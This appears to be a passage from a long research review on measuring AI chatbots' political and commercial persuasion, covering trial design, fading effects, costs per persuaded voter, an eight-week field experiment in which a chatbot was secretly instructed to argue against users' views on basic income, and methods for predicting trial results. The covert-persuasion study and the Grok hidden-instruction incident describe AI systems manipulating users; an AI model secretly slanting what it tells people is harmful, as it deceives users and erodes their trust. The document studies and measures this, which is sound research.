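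This could easily happen in an election trial. Trump supporters might walk away from the pro-Harris model and Harris supporters from the pro-Trump one, in equal numbers. Each model would then seem to have persuaded people. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, about 6% of the Americans, 10% of the Canadians and 11% of the Poles left after answering the initial questions. When a referee asked when people had dropped out, the researchers replied that their software hadn't saved unfinished chats. But they had compared the initial preferences of the Americans who remained. Those who finished talking to the pro-Harris model were, if anything, slightly more favourable to Trump at the start, whereas this kind of dropout would have left a group less favourable to him.

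Dropout is unlikely to explain the results of the petition trials, because the effects were large and few people left. In the second trial, 301 of 10,317 people dropped out. Even if all of them had been talking to a persuasive model and none would have signed, counting them would reduce the 19.7-point effect by less than four points.

### Participants who guess the purpose

Someone who has just heard seven minutes of arguments for a petition may rate it higher because that seems to be what the researchers want. The control group, which chatted about recycling, feels no such pressure, so comparing the groups doesn't remove this bias.

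It isn't always clear whether participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025), those in the election trials did. But the instructions that Lin and colleagues reproduce for the American trial told people that the study was about how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental". The researchers disclosed the persuasion afterward. If participants believed the instructions, they had less reason to give the answer the model was arguing for, but perhaps more reason to trust what it told them.

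The petition trials had 3,171 more responses than participants, so that many responses came from people who had already taken part. These people had presumably learned the purpose of the first trial when it ended. The researchers randomly assigned them too, so including them doesn't bias the comparison in the usual way, but they may have reacted differently from newcomers.

Measuring actions helps because handing over an email address takes more commitment than moving a slider, but people may also sign to please a researcher. The shopping experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because only 22% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot said they had noticed any bias. Most of the rest can't have been trying to please a sponsor they didn't know about.

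### Effects that fade

Most of these trials measured opinions within minutes of the conversation. In the first of the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained, so a shift of nine points would have shrunk to three or four. An effect measured on the day is therefore a poor guide to votes a month later. Early persuasion had also faded by election day in Kalla and Broockman's field experiments.

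Vargiu and Nai, who also refereed the election study, report that about a third of its effect on candidate preference lasted a month. That estimate relies less directly on randomization. Lin and colleagues calculated how well the change in each person's preference during the conversation predicted their change a month later, but they had randomized only which model each person talked to, not how much their preference changed. The method therefore assumes that changes the model caused last about as long as changes that would have happened anyway. Lin and colleagues ran simulations that supported the method.

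Comparing the original groups a month later avoids that assumption but is less precise. People who had talked to the pro-Harris model were still 3.0 points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump model, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 5.5. The groups differed by 0.04 points on voting for Trump, with an interval from about −2.6 to 2.6. This result is compatible with the other method's estimate that about two-thirds of the change in voting for Trump persisted, but it is unclear how much of that effect lasted.

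Although a signature lasts, the petition trials recorded signing right after the conversation, so they can't show whether signers went on to do anything else for the cause.

### What happened during the conversation

A randomized trial can also produce observational results, as when the DeepMind researchers examined how appeals to fear related to belief change. Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Opinions moved more when the chatbot suggested an action, such as calling a state representative, and less when it argued directly against the person. They warn that these are only correlations, because a chatbot may change its approach when the person agrees or resists.

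Salvi and colleagues found that chatbots sold sponsored books mainly by playing down the alternatives, but they give a similar warning about this result. People chose sponsored books more often when the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. But shoppers with no firm preference could have prompted the chatbot to describe the books this way and also been easier to steer.

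In the American election trial, people's preferences changed more in conversations where the model responded to their own concerns. Randomly changing the model's instructions tests the effect of personalization better than this correlation does. When Lin and colleagues told models in Poland not to personalize their arguments, the persuasive effect didn't fall detectably. This doesn't prove that the American correlation was misleading, because personalization wasn't strongly correlated with persuasion in Poland to begin with.

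Telling models not to use facts made them less persuasive. In Canada, the pro-Poilievre model increased the share of people who said they would vote for his party by 7.2 points with its normal instructions and by 2.5 points when it was told not to use facts. But the instruction also banned reasoning and critical thinking, and one referee called it "extremely lobotomizing". Chen and colleagues point out that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general, which could make it less persuasive even if the facts had little effect.

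## From paid conversations to ordinary chatbot use

A trial that pays people to talk to a persuasive chatbot makes sure they receive its message. In everyday life a voter has to come across the message first, and she may never discuss politics with a chatbot at all. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Across a population, the two steps multiply:

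effect on a population = share reached × effect on those reached

If a conversation raises support for a tax by 10 percentage points, and 2% of voters have that conversation, support among all voters rises by 0.2 points. The same arithmetic applied to the shoe shop's trial. In survey trials of chatbots, the share reached is nearly 100%.

### The cost of persuading one voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) used both steps to compare chatbots with campaign ads. In one survey experiment, some participants talked to a 2024 version of Claude that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay lower college fees, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. The chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 points immediately, but the effect of each had fallen to about 5 points five weeks later. In another experiment,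 which covered three issues, a slightly newer model was no more persuasive than real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds.

The researchers then estimated the cost of getting each message to voters. For the ads, they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a survey effect would remain on YouTube, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest, which reduced the lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05 points. Campaigns had recently paid about $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents per view, so persuading one voter would cost about $100 (5 cents ÷ 0.0005).

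They tried three ways of finding people to talk to the chatbot and assumed that each conversation would have the full 5-point effect.

| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Ads on Meta offering $1 for a conversation | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |

Here, a "persuaded voter" means one extra person who supports the policy about a month later, not an extra vote for a candidate.

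The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because the researchers credited it with 100% of its survey effect and the ads with only 1%. If they had credited the ads with 14%, the experts' median, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot figures. Chen and colleagues defend the 1% figure by pointing out that field experiments on campaigning find very little persuasion and that experts tend to be overconfident. It is reasonable to discount the ads more, since someone who types replies to a chatbot is at least paying attention. But 100% is generous, and the researchers noticed that people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the survey panel did.

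Better models would lower the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter. In the August 2025 trial on college fees, Chen and colleagues found that newer chatbots raised support about one and a half times as much as a campaign video did. If that whole advantage lasted a month, that cost would fall by about a third.

Finding enough people to talk to the chatbot is harder. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached all of them would persuade about 5,500. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the ad offering a dollar, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000 people. A campaign might get fewer replies than the university that ran this ad. A month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million people and persuade about 21,000.

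Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary ads are easier to scale than conversations, but under their own assumptions, the two methods have almost the same effect per person who sees an ad. The Meta ad led 0.9% of viewers into a conversation worth 5 points, or 0.044 points per viewer, while the YouTube ad was worth 0.05 points per viewer.

These costs apply to a campaign that has to buy each conversation. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has the users and could change what the chatbot tells them by adding a hidden instruction. In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once, but they might not notice a subtler change.

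### A hidden instruction about basic income

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a subtler version in a field experiment. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled to use a chatbot platform the researchers had built. The platform ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and could search the web and import people's preferences from their usual AI. Participants spent about four weeks getting used to it, partly by doing paid tasks such as planning a trip.

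The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a confidential instruction to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 did too, but at the end of the eight weeks they also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The experiment therefore included a conventional survey trial on the same issue with the same kind of people.

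The researchers chose basic income to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. Even so, after five weeks the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the people it was meant to persuade. The researchers then put an economics story in every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned at least once.

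The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Participants averaged about 65 conversations each, so that is roughly two mentions per person. But some people gave the chatbot many chances to raise the subject, and for four in ten it never came up.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the chatbot's side, in standard deviations (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
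| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero. It didn't appear in any of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment, which asked one question about basic income instead of three. Dropout probably didn't distort the results, because 81% of each group answered the final survey and those who answered were similar across groups.

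The overt conversation has an advantage in this comparison because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. They had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD effect lasted. In the *Science* experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the same share remained here, the overt conversation's effect would have fallen to about 0.14 SD, roughly four times the covert group's effect at the end of its eight weeks.

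Some of the overt effect may also come from people giving the answer they thought was expected. People in the overt conversation rated the chatbot 1.55 SD higher on "trying to persuade me" than people who had chatted about autumn, so most of them presumably knew it was meant to persuade them.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Splitting persuasion into its two steps shows why the covert effect was so much smaller. Assignment to the covert group raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. This is lower than 60% partly because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing that side. Dividing the effect on the whole group by 0.51 gives an effect of 0.068 SD on those reached (the complier average causal effect).

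0.36 ÷ 0.034 ≈ (1 ÷ 0.51) × (0.36 ÷ 0.068) ≈ 2 × 5

Limited exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about 2, and the weaker effect on those reached accounts for a factor of about 5. Even if the chatbot had made the same passing remarks to everyone, the effect would have been about a fifth of the overt one. The confidence interval for the 0.068 estimate runs from zero to 0.136, so the true value of the second factor could be below 3 or much higher than 5.

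The covert conversations were a weak treatment because the chatbot mentioned basic income only in passing. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. When the chatbot argued against basic income, it often acknowledged the policy's benefits before raising doubts. This may be why the covert effect seemed smaller among supporters of basic income (0.022 SD) than among opponents (0.057 SD), although the overt conversation moved supporters more than opponents.

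The models could persuade people when the conversation was about basic income. In a separate trial with 1,000 people on Prolific, one conversation with DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinions by 0.56 SD, and one with Claude Sonnet 5 moved them by 0.82 SD. Both figures are well above the 0.36 SD among the registered voters, so results from a paid survey panel may not carry over even to the same kind of conversation with other people.

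A covert instruction also had more effect when people were discussing the topic it was about. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. The chatbot secretly argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and gave the others a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 SD. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10 SD, and after nine weeks it was too small to detect.

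The main result may also be smaller because the effect faded before the final survey. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening within a day of that survey, and 0.059 SD among those with an opening in the previous week. This comparison is only suggestive, because people's use of the chatbot during the experiment determined which group they were in.

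Velez and colleagues also tested whether more exposure led to more persuasion. They used each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings that person would give the chatbot. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. This is only weak evidence that extra exposure wouldn't help, because if every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third, too little for a study of this size to detect reliably.

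### Detecting an effect of 0.034

The effects are measured in standard deviations, so the variance is 1. The formula used for ad experiments then gives a required sample of about 120 people per group (16 ÷ 0.36²) for the overt effect and about 13,800 (16 ÷ 0.034²) for the covert one.

Only 1,154 people in the covert group and 1,412 in the two comparison groups answered the final survey. With those numbers, a plain comparison of averages would have had a standard error of about 0.04, larger than the effect. The actual standard error was 0.018, mainly because the researchers already had six answers about basic income from each participant.

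The researchers used these answers to predict what each person would say at the end. Suppose a woman rated basic income 4 out of 5 in every early survey and a man always rated it 2. In a plain comparison, the difference between them adds noise because chance could put more people like her in one group. After adjustment, only differences between the predicted and actual answers count. If both people repeat their earlier ratings, neither adds noise.

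Reducing the standard error from 0.04 to 0.018 means removing about four-fifths of the variance, so each group needs about 2,800 people instead of 13,800. Retailers' data on past purchases removed much less of the variance in ad experiments, at most 40%, presumably because people's spending is less steady than their opinions on a policy.

Even with this adjustment, the study was small for the effect it found. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, a study like this would detect it only about 60% of the time with the preregistered one-sided test. As with small ad trials, an estimate that barely reaches significance in such a study is more likely to be too high than too low.

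### What participants noticed

Compared with the control group, the covert group rated the chatbot slightly higher on feeling biased (by 0.12 SD) and on trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or to keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). In standard deviations, the loss of goodwill was about three times the gain in persuasion. All four differences were only just significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. The researchers added these questions late in the experiment and treat them as exploratory.

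People didn't visibly change their behavior in the way they said they would. The covert group trusted the chatbot as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages. But participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so their steady use doesn't show that unpaid users would have stayed.

A company could try to persuade users more by arguing more openly, but this might annoy more of them. The researchers took 437 opening messages from covert conversations and had DeepSeek answer them again under the overt instruction. They scored both sets of replies with a model that predicts which answers users prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher, and 0.76 SD higher when the overt reply mentioned basic income. These scores are a proxy for what users like, so they indicate that overt persuasion would probably be unpopular, but they don't measure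 how many users would leave.

### How often people talk to chatbots about politics

A chatbot doesn't have to steer conversations toward politics if its users raise the subject themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in late September 2026, about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. The figures come from a random sample of 250,000 conversations, so 0.01% is about 25 conversations. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reports that 0.01% is the top of Anthropic's confidence interval, so the true share may be lower.

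The share of chatbot conversations that count as political depends heavily on the definition. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* puts politics at about half a percent of US conversations, next to home furnishing in a ranking of 189 topics. Of those political conversations, 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. On the field experiment's platform, 0.74% of conversations in August and September were about the midterm elections, and 0.04% were about abortion.

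A small share of conversations can still reach a larger share of people. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If 0.51% of all conversations are about elections and these are scattered at random among users, about a third of such users will have at least one. The real share is probably lower, because people who follow politics closely will have most of these conversations. Their opinions also tend to be the hardest to change. The same clustering happened with basic income, which only 60% of the covert group saw, although random scattering would have exposed nearly 90%.

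Political use also rises sharply around elections. Free Systems found that the share of political conversations rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day 2026, about 10% of US conversations on Claude's app touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The election share was about ten times September's, though only for one day. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that the share reached just over 1% before the 2024 election, but that figure covers several weeks and includes businesses that use Claude in their own products.

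Most people who asked Claude about the election on Election Day wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding in less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A slanted answer could plausibly influence votes most in these contests. Lin and colleagues' explanation for the small American effects wouldn't apply, because voters know far less about a candidate for county judge than they did about Trump. The chatbot also doesn't have to bring up the subject, because the voter does, and the effect of an answer given on Election Day has little time to fade before the person votes.

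Even then, the share of voters who ask a chatbot limits the effect. Suppose 2% of a county's voters ask about a judicial race, and slanted answers change the votes of a fifth of them. That changes 0.4% of votes, enough to decide only a very close race. If 20% of voters asked, it would change 4%. Nobody has yet run a trial of slanted answers to questions that voters choose to ask during an election.

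### What ordinary use might change

The field experiment's design probably made covert persuasion easier than it would normally be. Velez and colleagues chose a topic on which people are easy to persuade, and they expect smaller effects on more polarized issues. They also paid participants to keep talking to the chatbot and added features that steered conversations toward the economy. They estimate that without those features, it would have taken 11 more weeks to reach as many people.

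Other features of the study could have made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The instruction was deliberately restrained. The researchers also changed only the chatbot's prompt, and the *Science* experiments showed that training a model to persuade can make it more effective. A company could also have its chatbot draw on slanted sources. People may trust an assistant they have used for years more than one they have used for a month. Finally, participants had agreed to a study that might show them persuasive material, which could have put them on their guard.

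The volunteers were unusual too. Of the people the researchers emailed, fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, and those who did were more likely than registered voters in general to be Democrats and to have voted in 2022. It is hard to say which way this biases the result.

The researchers argue that a company would struggle to persuade people effectively without being detected, because more frequent or more forceful arguments are easier to notice. Outsiders can also send a chatbot the same questions every week and check whether its answers shift. This argument is strongest when a chatbot brings up a subject nobody asked about. Any single user would find it harder to notice a slant in answers to questions people do ask, although outside tests could still reveal it. The social media test is the closest evidence on that kind of slant. The researchers had paid its participants to discuss the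 topic, and the effect was about five times as large as the covert effect on basic income.

### The case against alarm

In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon argues that AI is unlikely to swing elections soon. He points out that political opinions are hard to change and that persuasive messages compete for attention with everything else people could read or watch. Participants in the trials were paid to talk to a model, and it is unclear whether people would do so without payment. He also expects people to discount what chatbots tell them when they disagree with it, as they already do with politicians and news outlets they distrust. He worries more that careless use of AI by governments and the media will erode trust in institutions, and that people will come to believe elections are unfair even if AI hardly affects them.

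The field experiment supports Simon's view that persuasive conversations are rare. It gives less support to his expectation that people will discount what a chatbot tells them, since the overt conversation changed opinions substantially even though participants rated it as biased. In a more recent article, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that the latest models have become very good at persuasion but doubts that this will easily turn into real-world influence.

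Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, similarly thinks that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab, but warns that people understand its persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, concluding that success in studies does not translate into real-world persuasion because there is no evidence of it outside them.

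The absence of visible cases is good evidence against very large effects, because polls would probably show it if chatbots were moving millions of voters by 20 points. It is much weaker evidence against small ones. An effect as large as the field experiment's would shift a vote by about one point, and without a control group nobody could separate that from the ordinary movement of opinion during a campaign.

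## Predicting experimental results from cheaper measurements

Randomized trials can detect small effects, but they are too slow and expensive to repeat for every ad campaign, or for every chatbot, topic and country. For ads, Gordon and colleagues propose Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE), which uses a platform's past experiments to estimate how a campaign's incremental effect relates to figures the platform already collects, such as last-click sales. PIE then predicts the effects of campaigns that had no control group.

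### How the method works

Matching and double machine learning compare individual users. PIE compares whole campaigns, and each past experiment gives it one labelled example, much as a photo marked "cat" does for a program learning to recognize cats. The procedure has five steps:

1. Calculate the effect in each past experiment, as the number of conversions (purchases, page views or other actions) that the ads added per dollar spent.
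2. Describe each campaign using only information the platform would have without a control group. Some of it is known in advance, such as the budget and the advertiser's industry. The rest comes in once the campaign is over, such as the share of people who saw the ad, the conversion rate in the test group, and last-click conversions.
3. Train a model to predict the effect from the description.
4. Check the model's predictions on experiments left out of its training.
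5. Use the model on campaigns that had no experiment.

Last-click conversions can be a useful input even when they badly overstate an ad's effect. The experiments have already measured the effects, so an input only has to rise and fall with them across campaigns. Suppose a platform has found from earlier experiments that about half of last-click sales are incremental, and it tests this rule on four new campaigns. All figures are per $1,000 spent.

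| Campaign | Last-click sales | Prediction (half of last-click sales) | Extra sales in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 30 | 15 | 17 |
| D | 40 | 20 | 19 |

Last-click attribution is a bad estimate of the ads' effect because it credits them with 100 sales when they caused 50. But it ranks the campaigns correctly, and halving its figures gives predictions that are never off by more than two sales.

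Some advertisers already apply a correction like this, using a single ratio from one experiment, but PIE can estimate a different correction for each kind of campaign. In Gordon and colleagues' data, about three-quarters of last-click conversions were incremental for e-commerce companies but only about half were for travel companies, so a single ratio would be wrong for at least one of the two groups.

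### What R² measures

Gordon and colleagues judge predictions by R², which compares their errors with the errors of someone who guesses the average effect for every campaign:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, predictions as accurate as always guessing the average have an R² of 0, and less accurate ones have a negative R². In the example, the average effect is 12.5 sales, and guessing it every time gives squared errors that add up to 125. The halving rule's squared errors add up to 10, so its R² is 1 − 10/125, or 0.92. The squared errors for unadjusted last-click sales add up to 770, so their R² is 1 − 770/125, or about −5.2.

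The researchers tested PIE on 998 Meta experiments from the winter of 2019–20, including the 663 from their earlier study. Many of the experiments measured several outcomes, so there were 2,226 effects to predict. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Basis for the prediction | R² |
|---|---|
| Last-click conversions within seven days, with no model | 0.19 |
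| PIE with campaign details known in advance | 0.35 |
| The same, plus the test group's conversion rate | 0.46 |
| The same, plus last-click conversions | 0.85 |
| PIE with all inputs | 0.88 |

Last-click conversions overstated the ads' effects by a third on average, but adding them to the model improved it more than anything else did. Ranking campaigns by last-click conversions gave an order that correlated at 0.89 with the experimental ranking. Gordon and colleagues think this is because people open Facebook or Instagram to look at posts, not to shop, so someone who stops to click an ad and then buys was probably influenced by it. People who click a search ad often already intend to buy, as eBay's customers did, so last-click conversions may be a much poorer predictor of a search ad's effect.

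The R² of 0.88 is probably somewhat too high, because an experiment that measured both page views and purchases could have one outcome in the training data and the other in the test data. When the researchers left all of an advertiser's experiments out of the training data and then predicted their results, R² was 0.72, still far above the 0.17 for last-click conversions on the same campaigns.

### Why decisions improve less than R²

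An advertiser usually needs to know only whether a campaign did well enough to repeat. Gordon and colleagues counted how often each measure disagreed with the experiment about whether a campaign succeeded, using a range of thresholds for success. PIE disagreed with the experiment in 8–12% of campaigns, and last-click attribution in 12–20%. For final-stage outcomes such as purchases, with the threshold at the median effect, the rates were about 12% and 19%. Switching from last-click attribution to PIE would prevent about seven wrong decisions per 100 such campaigns, a smaller gain than one might expect from the difference between 0.19 and 0.88.

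The four invented campaigns show why. Suppose a campaign needs 12 extra sales per $1,000 to break even. The halving rule gives the right decision for all four, and unadjusted last-click sales give the wrong one only for campaign B, despite an R² of −5.2. Last-click attribution overstates campaign D's effect by 21 sales, which greatly lowers R² but doesn't change the decision. In the Meta study, R² also gave more weight to expensive campaigns, whereas the count of decisions treated all campaigns equally.

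The mistakes made using last-click attribution were mostly approvals of campaigns that had failed, and seldom rejections of good ones. Mistakes made using PIE were more evenly divided between the two, so PIE would be most useful to advertisers whose main worry is wasting money.

### How many experiments, and how similar

With 50 experimental results to learn from, PIE's R² was only 0.37. It reached 0.72 with 400 results and 0.81 with 1,600.

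The model also needs to be trained on campaigns that resemble the ones it will be used on. To test this, the researchers trained one model on half of the travel campaigns and another on the same number of campaigns from other industries. They then used both to predict the experimental results of the remaining travel campaigns, and repeated the test for other kinds of campaign.

| Campaigns to predict | R², trained on the same kind | R², trained only on other kinds |
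|---|---|---|
| Aimed at new customers | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| E-commerce | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Travel | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Run in 2020 (other kind: run in 2019) | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Small advertisers | 0.86 | 0.30 |

The loss was 25 points for travel and 21.3 points for predicting 2020 from 2019. The result for small advertisers is rough, because there were only 55 examples. The loss across years is more worrying than it looks, because all the experiments took place between November 2019 and the start of March 2020, so the model was predicting campaigns only a few months newer than the ones it had learned from. Christmas shopping may account for some of this loss, since it affected only the 2019 campaigns.

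### What a version for AI persuasion would need

For AI, each labelled example would be a randomized trial on people, with one model, one set of instructions, one topic and one country. The inputs could include a model judge's score, how much simulated listeners change their opinions, how often the model uses manipulative techniques, and the length of its replies. Researchers could also use the change in people's opinions from before to after they talked to the model. Without a control group, that change is a biased estimate of the model's effect, but like last-click sales, it might still be a good predictor of the trial's result.

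The trials would have to measure the same thing. Some existing trials report points on a scale, while others report switches of side or petition signatures, and their control groups differ too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers name the population, the AI tool and the comparison condition in a paper's title, and publish their prompts. That would make it easier to find trials that can be combined, but researchers would still have to agree on an outcome. A predictor trained on changes of opinion may not predict behaviour, because the petition trials found no clear link between the two.

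Randomized trials of AI are multiplying (Wani, 2026, *AI RCTs Are Booming*), but only those that measure persuasion in comparable ways would be useful here. The *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the best starting point because they used the same scale for every model and issue. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) adds a randomized experiment in which 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals.

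The *Science* experiments had 76,977 participants across 707 issues, or about 109 per issue, whereas the median Meta experiment had 7.4 million. Treating each issue as a labelled example would therefore give noisy labels, which limit how high R² can go. Suppose the true effects on different issues have a standard deviation of four points, and sampling error in the measured effects has a standard deviation of about four points too. Half of the variance in the labels is then noise, and even a perfect predictor of the true effects would have an R² of only about 0.5.

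More precise trials would be expensive but feasible. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points and researchers want a standard error of one point. Solving 25 × √(2/n) = 1 gives 1,250 people per group, or 2,500 per trial. Four hundred such trials, the number at which PIE reached 0.72, would need a million participants. They would cost about $2.4 million at the $2.39 per conversation that campaign researchers paid on Prolific. But Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so each would have to take part about nine times. Researchers would need fewer participants if they shared one control group among several models and adjusted for people's earlier answers.

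PIE also assumes that a campaign reaches people in the same way whether or not the platform is running an experiment. That is reasonable for ads, because users don't know about the experiment, but much less so for chatbot trials, which pay people to have the conversation. More funding wouldn't solve this problem. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, one overt conversation moved opinions about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert persuasion. A predictor trained only on paid conversations could not learn that difference. It would need data from experiments on ordinary use, which are much rarer.

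### Whether current proxies predict human reactions

This is worth doing only if the proxy scores contain some information about people. The evidence on model judges conflicts. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasive dialogue, used a model to score human replies and compared the scores with whether each reply had earned a delta on ChangeMyView. It reports a high ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful reply outscores a randomly chosen unsuccessful one.

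Chen and colleagues had eight models judge pairs of replies to the same ChangeMyView post and found much weaker agreement. Half of the replies were successful, meaning they had earned a delta. The study's error rates imply that GLM-4.7 accepted about 38% of the successful replies and 27% of the unsuccessful ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 84% and 75%. GLM-4.7 was much too strict and Gemini much too lenient. Calibration could correct these biases, but it can't add information that the scores don't contain, and both judges were only about ten percentage points more likely to accept a successful reply than an unsuccessful one. Even GPT-5.5, the best of the eight, had a gap of only about 18 points.

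The two studies may be less contradictory than they look. ROC-AUC depends only on how a judge ranks replies, so it doesn't penalize a judge for being too lenient. Two replies to the same post may also be harder to tell apart than replies from different discussions. Neither study measured an incremental effect, since both relied on deltas.

In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) compared simulated people with the results of two randomized field experiments that had tried to raise COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. They gave language models a description of each participant and of the treatment that person had received, such as a message or a cash payment, and asked for the probability that the person got vaccinated.

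In the part of the Swedish trial that the researchers held out for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Their four models, trained on data from eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys, predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o, with no extra training, came close with a prediction of 4.2 points, but the trial's results were public before GPT-4o's training ended, so they may have been in its training data.

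The researchers then trained the four models on a pilot made up of a fifth of the trial's participants. The models predicted vaccination rates well, but their estimates of treatment effects mostly reproduced the pilot's errors. The Swedish payment had raised vaccination by only 1.6 points in the pilot, and models trained on the pilot alone estimated its effect at 1.6 to 2.8 points. Across both trials, these models' errors were statistically indistinguishable from those of a forecast that no treatment would have any effect.

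Predicting what people will do is therefore different from predicting how a treatment will change it. In Sweden, the same models predicted fairly well which individuals would get vaccinated but missed most of the payment's effect. These results only partly test whether something like PIE could work for persuasion, because the treatments weren't conversations, the models were far weaker than today's best, and eight earlier experiments are very few to learn from when PIE did poorly with 50.

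Simulated participants can also supplement a human trial instead of replacing it. Batistoni and colleagues estimated the effect from models' predictions for a large group, then corrected the estimate using the prediction errors in a smaller group with known outcomes. With this correction, bad predictions reduce precision but don't bias the result. In Sweden, the best gain was equivalent to adding about 250 people to a sample of 1,657. A simple regression on four questions about vaccine attitudes did almost as well. Persuasion trials that measure people's opinions beforehand may already get most of this benefit without a language model.

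Researchers building a predictor would also have to decide which proxies to include. Dementaviciute and colleagues looked for design features that might explain why some persuasion tests agree, such as whether a test uses dialogue, how long it runs and who scores it. After they corrected for the number of features tried, none reliably explained the agreement. Tests that disagree can still be useful together if each measures something different about a model. But learning how much weight to give each of nine tests takes many human trials, and testing all 15 models in that study on people would give only 15 examples per topic.

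### New generations of models

A prediction is reliable only while the relationship it depends on stays the same. PIE's R² fell by 21 points over a few months, even though the platform was still showing the same kinds of ads to the same kinds of people. A new generation of language models could be a larger change, since its training, its style and the instructions it responds to may all differ.

In the *Science* experiments, telling a model to rely on facts and evidence made it more persuasive, so a predictor trained on them would have predicted the same for GPT-5. But GPT-5 was less persuasive when Chen and colleagues gave it such an instruction.

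Stronger models can also exceed the range of the prediction method or the judge's scores. A random forest averages results from its training data, so it can't predict an effect larger than the largest one in that data. If no model in the data moved opinions by more than 12 points, the forest can't predict 20, however high the judge's score. Other methods can predict larger effects, but only by assuming how the trend continues. And if a new model gets five out of five from the judge for nearly every reply, the score can't show how much more persuasive it is than the last one.

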